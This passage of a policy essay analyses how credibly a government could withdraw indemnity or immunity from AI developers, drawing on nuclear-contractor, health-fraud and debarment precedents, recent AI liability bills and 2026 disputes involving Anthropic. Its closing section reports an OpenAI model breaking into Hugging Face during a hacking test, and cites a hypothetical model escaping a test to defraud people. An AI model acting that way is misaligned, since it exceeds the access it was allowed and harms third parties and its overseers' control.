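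So the university stayed without its usual protection, though it probably still had some. DuPont had already told the department that it wanted to stop running the Savannah River weapons reactors, and Nature expected that renewing the Act would make it easier to replace DuPont. Contractors evidently cared about indemnity, but there is much less evidence that they would have refused indemnity with a recovery clause, because the government never offered it to them.

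Having several contractors did not help the government, because they all opposed the same clause. An agency with ten suppliers can replace one that breaks a rule, but it would struggle to replace all ten if they refused to sign. In an AI scheme, the government could offer a lower indemnity fee to the first developers that accept forfeiture. Each developer would then have to consider what its rivals might gain by signing, which would make a united refusal harder to maintain.

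### The penalties Congress chose

The Senate Energy Committee had already reduced the penalties that passed 94 to 0. In April 1987, it approved fines of up to $10 million when a nuclear incident occurred. Several contractors wrote that they might stop working for the department. A month later the committee's chairman, Bennett Johnston, said the committee may have acted "improvidently," explaining that he had not known how little profit contractors earned. An attempt to restore the $10 million fine failed 7 to 9. The final law allowed fines of up to $100,000 a day, with criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations.

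At that rate, a single violation would have to continue for more than ten years before the fines equaled the $375 million Rocky Flats settlement.

The department was slow to use its new power. It published its enforcement procedures in 1993 and took its first enforcement actions in 1996. In a 1999 review, GAO counted roughly 30 actions over the first three years, with penalties totaling about $1.8 million, an average of around $60,000 each. Later fines have mostly been in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

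Nonprofit contractors initially faced even less risk of penalties. The 1988 law exempted seven named contractors at nine laboratories and let the Department of Energy forgive fines on other educational institutions. Congress ended these exemptions in 2005. The department explains that a nonprofit's civil penalties now can't exceed the fees it received in the contract year of the violation. An AI statute should not copy this formula, because a developer that receives no fee from the government would have a penalty limit of zero, or could at least argue that it does.

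In 1987 the Department of Energy warned of a veto over severe penalties, but in 1998 it told Congress that the fines were a valuable tool for making contractors take safety seriously. The department was judging its own program, but its change of position suggests that officials may become comfortable with a penalty once they have used it a few times and no contractor has left.

In the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group's *Response to U.S. Department of Energy Notice of Inquiry* (2021), 11 companies cited civil penalties, fee cuts, non-renewal and debarment to argue that the department already had enough power over them. But they said an exclusion for gross negligence would force them to assume they had no nuclear cover at all. A drafter who accepts small fines as a first step should expect the industry to cite them later as an argument against a stronger penalty.

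Cutting a contractor's fee has probably been the more serious penalty. In February 2014, a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository stopped accepting waste for about three years. The government paid the laboratory's operator about a tenth of the roughly $63 million it could have earned that year. The laboratory stayed open, and officials did not have to prove gross negligence because the contract let them judge the operator's performance.

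### Pfizer and the subsidiary that pleaded guilty

American health law shows how officials behave when a severe penalty is automatic. Officials must bar a company convicted of certain health-care crimes from selling to Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, for at least five years. That might put a large drug company out of business.

In September 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal marketing of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. The record supports the common belief that a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty so that Pfizer could keep its Medicare business. *Feds Found Pfizer Too Big to Nail* (2010), a CNN investigation by Drew Griffin and Andy Segal, found that Pfizer had set up the subsidiary in 2007 while settling an earlier case, and that the subsidiary had never sold a pill. Only the subsidiary lost access to Medicare.

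Michael Loucks, the prosecutor who oversaw the case, explained this to CNN. He said that convicting Pfizer would have led to its exclusion and hurt employees who had done nothing wrong. As an official, he had little reason to invent that. Patients would also have had to switch medicines or pay for them themselves.

Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, the largest health-fraud settlement up to that time, and had to accept five years of monitoring. But the payment equaled only about 17 days of its 2008 revenue, and the government imposed the law's most feared penalty, exclusion from federal health programs, on a shell company.

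An AI developer could do something similar by putting each model and its indemnity in a separate subsidiary. The statute should therefore apply a forfeiture to every company that controls the model or shares in its profits. Officials determined to spare the parent company may still find a way, and an automatic penalty gives them a strong reason to look for one.

Federal officials handled the medical-device maker Synthes better in 2010. Its subsidiary Norian had tested a bone cement on patients without authorization, and three had died during surgery. Norian pleaded guilty. Officials made Synthes sell Norian instead of excluding Synthes from the health programs, and another device company bought the business the following year. Hospitals could still get the rest of Synthes's products. Four executives also went to prison for several months each, which did not disrupt supply either.

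### How often large contractors lose federal work

Debarment, which bars a company from new federal contracts, is common for small offenders and rare for large ones. Federal agencies debarred about 1,900 companies and individuals in the 2014 fiscal year. In *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, examined 43 of the government's largest contractors. These contractors had paid about $3.4 billion in fines and settlements since 1990, but agencies had suspended or debarred only one of them, for five days.

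That is about 2 percent over more than a decade, but it doesn't show that agencies were afraid to act in the other 42 cases. Many of the companies had settled without admitting anything, and agencies are supposed to use debarment to protect the government from future misconduct, not to punish past misconduct. A company that has fired the people responsible can argue that it is now safe to work with. Jessica Tillipman defends the system on roughly these grounds in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012), and points out that large companies can afford the compliance programs that persuade an agency to keep working with them.

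In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner take the opposite view. They argue that companies that bribe foreign officials treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that debarment would deter them if agencies used it. Tillipman is probably right about the law, and Stevenson and Wagoner are right that a chief executive would notice that agencies don't use debarment. If the state wants forfeiture of an AI indemnity to punish past conduct, the statute has to make that purpose explicit. Otherwise a developer could avoid forfeiture by hiring a new safety team after the disaster.

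The Air Force punished Boeing in 2003 after finding that the company had thousands of pages of a competitor's documents about a rocket contract. It suspended three Boeing units from new work for 20 months and moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed Martin. Like BP's later ban, the suspension covered only part of the company's government business. The Air Force could punish Boeing this way because Lockheed had a comparable rocket.

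Three years later, the two companies merged their launch businesses. No competitor could then have taken over the largest military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX for them in 2015, so the same penalty would have grounded the government's own satellites. A merger can thus weaken a threat that was credible when the legislature wrote it. Competition regulators rarely count this against a merger, but they should when it involves developers that hold an indemnity.

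### When a smaller penalty deters more

Suppose the developer in the invented case skips a safety test and a disaster follows. Forfeiting its indemnity would cost it $40 billion, but if the government enforces forfeiture only 5 percent of the time, the expected cost is $2 billion. A $5 billion penalty enforced 60 percent of the time has an expected cost of $3 billion. The smaller penalty deters more as long as the government enforces it more than 40 percent of the time.

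Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) showed that a state can save money on detection by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more, because a fine of 100 with a 1 percent chance of punishment has the same expected cost as a fine of 1 that is certain. This works only if the size of the fine doesn't affect whether anyone imposes it. James Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) dropped that assumption. Jurors who dread punishing an innocent person ask for more proof when the penalty is heavier, so a larger fine can lead to more crime. An official who needs the offender's products has another reason to hesitate to impose a heavy penalty.

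However, the two expected penalties compared above, $2 billion and $3 billion, are both too small to make the developer run the test. Skipping it saves the developer a net $0.7 billion and leads to disaster 5 percent of the time, so the expected penalty after a disaster would have to be at least $14 billion.

The smaller penalty works if the state imposes it when an inspector finds the skipped test, without waiting for a disaster. It then applies to every detected breach, not just the one in 20 that leads to disaster. A $5 billion penalty would deter the developer if the chance of having to pay it were at least 14 percent. Even if inspectors found only half of all skipped tests and the government penalized 60 percent of those, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, about twice what the developer saves.

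A mid-sized penalty can deter more than the smallest one. Suppose the chance that the government enforces a penalty fell in a straight line from 60 percent for a $5 billion penalty to 5 percent for a $40 billion one. The expected cost to the developer would then be highest, at about $7.3 billion, for a penalty of roughly $22 billion, which the government would enforce about a third of the time. Nobody knows how the chance of enforcement actually changes with the size of the penalty, but a legislature could learn something about it by watching how officials use a range of penalties on breaches that have harmed nobody.

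The reasoning also fails in several other situations:

- The developer may gain more than usual by breaking the rule. If beating a rival to market made a skipped test worth $4 billion, a $5 billion penalty would fail unless the government enforced it at least 80 percent of the time. Forfeiture after a disaster would fail even if it were certain, because 5 percent of 40 is only 2. The state would have to block the release.
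- A small, regular penalty can become a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe a well-known example in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. A company is not a tired parent, but its managers may also feel freer to break a rule once they can put the fine in a budget.
- Officials may choose the milder penalty in cases where they would otherwise have imposed the full one. If a statute offers both, the developer shouldn't add $2 billion and $3 billion together, because the milder option may reduce the chance of full forfeiture to almost nothing.
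- A nearly bankrupt developer has little left to lose. If it owns $12 billion and has a retention of $10 billion, a $5 billion penalty after a disaster can take only $2 billion from it.

### Graduated forfeiture

A penalty after a disaster can still be smaller than full forfeiture. In the invented case, the smallest penalty that works is $14 billion, provided the government imposes it every time. The developer would pay $24 billion of the damage instead of $10 billion and keep $26 billion. Since the developer would probably survive, the $60 billion that its survival is worth to the government would have little effect on the decision to impose the penalty.

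The obvious ways of reducing a developer's protection differ more than they seem to.

| Form of penalty | Extra cost to the developer after a $200 billion disaster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rises from $10 billion to $24 billion | $14 billion | Too weak unless enforcement is almost certain |
| Indemnity stops once the damage passes $100 billion | $40 billion, everything it has left | Harshest in the largest disasters |
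| Loss of cover for one model | $40 billion if that model caused the harm, otherwise nothing | The developer may have only one model that matters |
| Exclusion from new cover | Nothing now, about $0.8 billion for each later model | Weak if cover is optional, and may close the company if it is compulsory |

A higher retention is a better penalty than a lower limit on the indemnity, because the extra cost to the developer stays the same as the damage grows. If the limit were lowered to $100 billion, the developer would pay nothing extra in a $90 billion disaster. Above $100 billion, it would owe every additional dollar, and at $140 billion it would have lost everything it owned. The lower limit would therefore penalize the developer only in larger disasters, when the government most wants to avoid ruining it.

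The developer could also pay a percentage of the damage above its retention. At 10 percent, it would owe an extra $19 billion after a $200 billion disaster and an extra $59 billion after a $600 billion disaster. The second amount is more than the developer has, so this share needs its own dollar cap. Under each of these arrangements, the state should still pay victims in full and then bill the developer.

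Withdrawing indemnity for a single model suits a breach that concerns only that model, such as a skipped test. The statute would need to define what counts as the same model, because a developer might otherwise retrain the model slightly and rename it to regain cover. It should treat all versions derived from the same original weights as one model unless the agency agrees that a new version has passed the missing test.

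Exclusion from new indemnity cover makes more sense when the problem is the company itself, for instance if managers lied to an auditor. The exclusion should last for a fixed minimum period and end only after an outside audit. For most developers, a two-year exclusion would affect several models. As with BP and Boeing, the government would keep whatever it already uses, so officials would be more willing to impose the penalty, but the developer would lose less.

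A sensible schedule would set a minimum as well as a maximum penalty for each kind of breach. In the invented case, a developer that carelessly missed a listed safeguard might face a retention of $24 billion. If it missed the safeguard knowingly, the retention might rise to about $33 billion, enough to deter if enforcement were only 60 percent likely. A developer that concealed a breach could still lose its whole indemnity. Without a minimum, officials under pressure would tend to reduce penalties toward zero, and without a middle range they might excuse the breach entirely, as the farm committees did.

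Fultz wrote that if Congress penalized contractors, it should consider who would end up paying, since the Energy Department generally reimbursed its contractors' costs. The 2001 House bill would have barred the department from reimbursing the penalty directly or indirectly. An AI developer that sells to the government could also pass on a penalty, less visibly, by raising its prices. A contract rule can stop the developer from billing the penalty as a cost, but only a competing supplier can stop it from charging more at the next renewal.

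The penalty can also fall on individuals. Executives who approved a breach could forfeit several years of bonuses and shares, and the state could bar them from running a covered developer. After the maker of OxyContin pleaded guilty to misleading marketing in 2007, health officials excluded three of its executives from federal programs for 12 years, although an appeals court later told the officials to justify the length. These penalties do not interrupt the company's services. They are less useful when the person responsible is a researcher the company cannot replace, or a founder who controls the company and is too rich for a fine to deter.

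### Making the developer replaceable

Reducing the government's dependence on a developer makes every penalty more credible, including full forfeiture. Suppose the firm's $60 billion value to the government in the invented case represents 12 months of disruption at $5 billion a month. If hospitals, banks and agencies could switch to another supplier in three months, the loss would fall to $15 billion. Victim-protecting forfeiture would bring the government $70 billion in savings and deterrence, so enforcement would still be worthwhile even if litigation cost $50 billion.

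A substitute is of little use if nobody has tried it. Agencies could run a small share of their ordinary work on a second developer's model and switch all of it over for one day each year. They would then find out, while the first supplier was still available, which systems depend on one company's tools or security clearances. Two suppliers cost more than one, and the second may be worse. A government could reasonably pay for a second supplier for a hospital network but not for an office chatbot.

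The second supplier also has to be independent of the first. If both rent computers from the same cloud company, they could both go offline if that company cut them off. The second supplier might also have skipped the same safety test as the first, so an agency should check that supplier's audit results as part of the annual exercise.

When a penalty removes one of a few suppliers, the others can become harder to penalize, as happened in auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its indictment over the Enron scandal, leaving four global firms to audit most large companies. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in exchange for $456 million and outside monitoring. They had other reasons for leniency, including KPMG's cooperation, but a conviction might have left only three firms.

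If a developer has no substitute, the government can prepare to replace its owners while keeping the service running. The nuclear laboratories work roughly this way, because the government owns the sites and contractors manage them. When a new consortium took over Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stayed and work continued. The University of California belonged to both the outgoing consortium and the new one, so the change of contractor did not remove every responsible party.

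Britain has a similar arrangement for private energy suppliers. Bulb, which served about 1.5 million homes, failed in November 2021. A court appointed administrators whose first duty was to keep supplying its customers, and the government lent the money to buy energy. Octopus, a rival supplier, took over the customers in December 2022. The investors could lose their stake without customers losing their energy supply, although taxpayers bore a large risk for a year.

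A continuity plan for an AI developer would need to give temporary managers control of several things at once:

- The model's weights, the software that runs it, and the passwords and security keys. A trustee could hold encrypted copies, though each additional copy is another one to steal.
- Computing power. Data-center contracts often let the owner cancel if a customer becomes insolvent, so the statute should require suppliers to continue for perhaps a year at the existing price.
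- The few dozen engineers who know how to keep the service running. The developer should set aside money in advance to pay them for staying, because they could find other jobs within days.
- Enough cash for about six months of operation, which the developer's lenders can't seize.

The agency should test the plan by having an outside team start the model from the stored copy and run it for a week. If the team can't, the developer should have to fix the problem before its indemnity begins. That is a good time to insist on a fix, because the state hasn't yet promised anything.

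Keeping the service running can also be dangerous if the model caused the disaster, so new owners shouldn't simply switch the same version back on. The plan has to include an older model or a competitor's that can handle the most important work, even if less well. Hospitals might need to use a slower system for several months, and they should know before the disaster which tasks it can't do.

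## Testing the AI proposals and the government's conduct so far

Legislators have begun to write bills that would protect AI developers on conditions. Five questions show how much force those conditions would have:

1. What does a developer lose by breaking one?
2. Which breaches count?
3. Who decides whether a breach happened?
4. Does anyone still pay the victims?
5. Can anybody spare the company?

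Trout's insurance program and the CSIS backstop fail on the first question because neither has a rule for withdrawing protection. Four other proposals had such a rule, at least in their original form.

- The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses them to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee.
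- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for the largest disasters. Despite the similar name, it is not the Safety Measures Act that Illinois passed in 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026.
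- California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a legal defense for developers whose models a private body had certified. The governor signed a very different version in September 2026.
- Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that government should license private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would be safe from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

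### Why losing immunity helps victims

All four proposals originally offered some form of *immunity*, under which a victim cannot successfully claim against the developer. Under an indemnity, the victim keeps the claim and the state pays it. The table shows who bears the $200 billion of harm in the invented case, in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Developer pays | State pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
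| Indemnity in force | 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Indemnity lost, with simple withdrawal | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Immunity in force | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Immunity lost | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Simple withdrawal of an indemnity takes 150 from victims, while ending an immunity gives them 50, so the second threat is much easier to carry out. If the government weights a dollar of unpaid harm at 1.5, as before, the 50 the developer pays victims is worth 75 to the government. Deterrence adds 30, bringing the total to 105, well above the 60 the government would lose if the firm collapsed.

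The threat has to be slightly more credible to work under immunity than under the indemnity. An immune developer has no retention to pay, so it gains nothing by making a disaster less likely. The safety test costs it $1 billion in delay, while skipping the test has an expected cost of $2.5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing immunity. It therefore runs the test only if that chance is at least 40 percent, compared with 35 percent under the indemnity.

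Immunity also costs the treasury nothing on paper, which may be why legislators have proposed it more readily than indemnity. But none of these proposals would replace a government backstop, because most of the harm would go uncompensated even after the developer lost its immunity.

| Proposal | What the developer loses | Which breach counts | Who decides | Who pays victims while protection lasts | Who could spare the company |
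|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional use | Missing documents, a late update that causes harm, or recklessness | A court | Perhaps the professional | Congress |
| SB 3444 | Immunity for mass harm | Missing documents, ignoring its own protocol before release, or reckless or intentional harm | A court | Nobody, unless another party is liable | The legislature |
| SB 813 in March 2025 | A defense to injury and property claims | Falling below the certifier's standards, or intentional misconduct | The certifier or a court | Nobody, unless another party is liable | The certifier |
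| SB 813 as enacted | Nothing | None | Nobody | The developer, if liable under ordinary law | Nobody needs to |
| Ball's proposal | Immunity for misuse by users | Breaking the certifier's standards, or gross negligence, recklessness or deceit | The certifier, a government commission or a court | The person who misused the model | The certifier or the commission |

### Conditions that a careless developer could meet

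The RISE Act mainly requires disclosure. Before deploying a product, the developer has to publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior. It also has to warn professionals about known failures. It can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill grants blanket immunity. That is fair, because the bill excludes recklessness and willful misconduct, and wouldn't cover a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid.

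However, it requires no audit and no particular safeguard. A developer could disclose that it had not tested for a serious danger and keep its immunity, unless a court thought skipping the test was reckless. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so a thin one would be enough if every developer published thin ones.

The rule for updates is weaker still. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update proximately caused. Suppose a developer discovers on May 1 that its product sometimes gets children's drug doses wrong, and doesn't update its documents. A child harmed on May 20 couldn't rely on the update rule, because the 30 days wouldn't have passed. The family of a child harmed on June 10 would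 have to show that the doctor would have read the update and acted differently. If the doctor never read model cards, the developer would probably win.

A developer that never publishes documents is in a worse position, because its immunity never begins and the victim doesn't have to prove that the missing documents mattered. The bill also requires developers to maintain their documents "continuously," and a victim's lawyer could argue that an outdated card breaks this condition, so the victim doesn't have to prove causation. A judge would probably apply the more specific update rule, but the bill should make clear which rule applies.

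Illinois's SB 3444 comes closer to the conditions of an AI backstop, because a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it. But the developer would only have to follow the protocol "prior to the release." A developer that promised to monitor for dangerous use but stopped a month after release would keep its immunity unless a court found that it had caused the harm recklessly.

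The developer can also skip the protocol and the report if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. The developer makes that judgment first, and a court can review it only after the disaster. A developer with a similar protocol also counts as compliant if it agrees to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or if it lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Its agreement with the agency has to provide for testing, but the developer doesn't have to pass the tests. The bill doesn't explain what happens if a developer agrees to follow the European requirements and then breaks that agreement.

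Under another clause, a developer can qualify for immunity by complying with a similar safety law in another state. California already requires large developers to publish and implement a safety framework, and gives them no immunity for doing so. A developer could argue that obeying the California law qualifies it for immunity in Illinois.

Oddly, SB 3444 gives developers immunity only for very large harms and leaves ordinary liability in place for smaller ones. The immunity covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, if a model either helps someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or does something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose model autonomously destroyed $900 million of property could owe all of it, but could owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion.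 With a retention, the developer would instead pay the first $10 billion of every disaster.

Ball considers the opposite limit, under which immunity would apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would have no protection, or the law would presume that it had taken reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise. This makes much more sense for catastrophes, although Ball prefers full immunity because it gives developers more reason to join. He also notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

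Ball's main conditions are stricter than those in either bill. Certifiers would audit each developer every year against technical standards. They would certify the whole company rather than a single model, so a developer couldn't regain protection by renaming a model. A grossly negligent developer would lose its protection even if its certificate was current. But Ball doesn't define gross negligence, the term that caused the long dispute over the Monarch.

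### Courts, certifiers and the power to spare

Under the RISE Act and SB 3444, a victim sues, the developer claims immunity, and a judge decides whether the developer met the conditions. No official has to be willing to punish an important company, and no agency can grant a waiver. This is an advantage over an indemnity that an agency has to withdraw, and it would survive a change of government.

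It is also slow, and victims have to find the evidence themselves. Any developer that used the federal shortcut would send Illinois's attorney general a certificate, and a false statement in it would violate the bill. But the bill has no procedure for revoking immunity and sets no penalty for the false statement. A developer that broke its protocol would face no consequences before a disaster, when enforcement is easiest.

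Certification could fill that gap, but the early version of SB 813 had a timing flaw. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a developer could use the defense if its model was certified when the plaintiff was injured. The certifier was supposed to revoke the certificate of a model that fell below its standards, but if it did so only after a disaster, the developer would keep its defense against everyone already hurt. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless developer could rely on a current certificate.

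The attorney general could also revoke the certifier's authority if a model it had approved caused significant harm, but this could leave the developer's defense intact.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored breaches, and every company that certifier had certified would lose immunity. He expects this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier, since each would fear losing protection because of another developer's disaster.

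The bank-rescue models in *Too many to fail* suggest the opposite could happen. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. Officials would hesitate to revoke it, and developers who foresaw this would feel safer with that certifier than with a strict one that had only one client. The threat of revocation would work better if compliant developers had, say, 60 days to move to another certifier and kept their protection in the meantime.

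A certifier also has its own reason not to revoke a developer's certificate. Ball wants certifiers to compete, partly on cost, and developers can choose among them, so a certifier that revokes a large client's certificate could lose that client and scare off others. The commission's audits would reduce this problem but not remove it. Ball also leaves open whether a revocation would apply to harm that had already occurred, which is the same timing problem as in SB 813.

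### What California actually enacted

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no immunity and no defense. Older summaries of the bill are wrong on this point, which is the most important one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action," so a developer could cite its audit to a jury and still lose.

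The law creates a register of approved auditors instead. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill in the legislature, calls it a voluntary framework, and no developer has to hire one of the auditors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules.

Those rules must include a procedure for suspending or ending an auditor's approval. The agency has to consider factors including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failures to follow professional standards and lapses in cybersecurity. The procedure applies to auditors, not developers, so the law has no procedure for revoking a developer's certificate.

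The Judiciary Committee's analysis had opposed the basic idea of the original bill, arguing that immunity makes companies less careful and forces injured people to absorb losses they aren't responsible for. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers also opposed the bill. Fathom, the organization that sponsored it, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper, though he wrote that the views in it were his own.

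Ball has serious arguments for immunity. He points out that nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that AI could become as basic to the economy. Without immunity, juries would have to decide which misuses of something as general as intelligence a developer should have foreseen. He also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in injury lawsuits, compared with about 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

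The vaccine comparison is a good argument for paying victims through a fund, but Ball's proposal has no fund. A hospital that loses patients because a criminal used a certified model could sue the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. The developer would get much of the protection that a vaccine maker has, but victims wouldn't get the compensation available to people injured by vaccines. The enacted SB 813 does not change victims' claims, and it could still provide auditors whom the state can disqualify, which an indemnity scheme would need.

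### Eighteen days without two models

The federal government has no AI indemnity to withdraw, but in 2026 it twice took something valuable away from a leading developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the faster action. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It complied by switching both models off for all customers, but kept its other models available.

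The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, and the government does not appear to have published its own evidence.

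The order was an export control, which Washington normally uses to restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major use of these laws directly against AI models. The Commerce Department administered the controls, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced their end.

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organizations in late June. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day.

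According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. MeriTalk reports that the company also introduced new filters to block harmful requests about cyberattacks and promised the government access to models before release. Lutnick said in a post, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

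The government may have backed down in 18 days because important customers needed the models. Defenders of power grids and similar systems regained access first, which fits that explanation. But they were also among the customers least likely to misuse the models, so a careful regulator might have chosen the same order.

The halt also resembles a kind of early penalty that tends to work, in which the state blocks a model until the developer adds a missing safeguard. If the new filters fixed the weakness officials had found, lifting the order was right and not a retreat. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because no published rule defined the weakness and no published finding explained why the repair was good enough.

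The order weakens the idea that officials won't act against a product they have already examined. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so acting against the model risked embarrassing the government. Someone in government was willing to take that risk, although testing a model isn't the same as approving it and different officials may have been involved.

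### Punishing a developer for its restrictions

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic lasted much longer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) traces it to a $200 million contract. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the military's classified networks. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

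On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes broader initial orders, which permanently banned Anthropic's products in every federal agency and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military."

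The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge temporarily blocks the designation | |
| April 8 | | Appeals court declines to suspend the designation |
| August 27 | Judge sets the designation aside | |
| September 25 | | Appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
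| November 18 | | Government opposes the request |

Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the government had appealed the California injunction within a week. The California judge later ruled on the full case and called the government's evidence for its actions "slim." The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court decided that openly enforcing contract limits did not qualify. It also found that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech about AI safety.

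The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason.

In April, three judges had already shown some reluctance to interfere by refusing to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

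Anthropic is seeking a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's reply that the case raises no question important enough for the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but the split on the panel makes the prediction plausible.

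This is the best evidence so far that the US government will cut off an AI supplier whose products it is using. The department removed Claude, Anthropic's model, from military systems. But the contract was worth about 0.01 percent of the $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic later prepared to sell shares, so losing it did not threaten the company's survival. The ban on all business with defense contractors might have done so, but the September ruling covers only the contractors' work for the department.

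The dispute is also nearly the opposite of a safety forfeiture, because the department punished the company for keeping restrictions on its model. Broad wording made that possible. If a statute let officials withdraw an indemnity from any developer that created an "unacceptable risk," a defense secretary could argue that a model's refusal to select targets was one. A closed list of safeguards would protect developers from this, and the statute could add that following a listed safeguard never counts as a breach.

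### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July of the same summer, by contrast, OpenAI's own AI broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. None of the immunity proposals would likely have shielded OpenAI. No licensed professional was serving a client, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and SB 813 protects nobody. Ball specifically excludes harm from a developer's internal use of a model, and in 2025 he gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes a test and starts defrauding people.

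Officials responded mostly by asking questions. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the incident didn't prompt it. News reports through early October mention no fine, lost contract or federal order to suspend a model because of the incident.

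OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, but that was the company's own decision. It began releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

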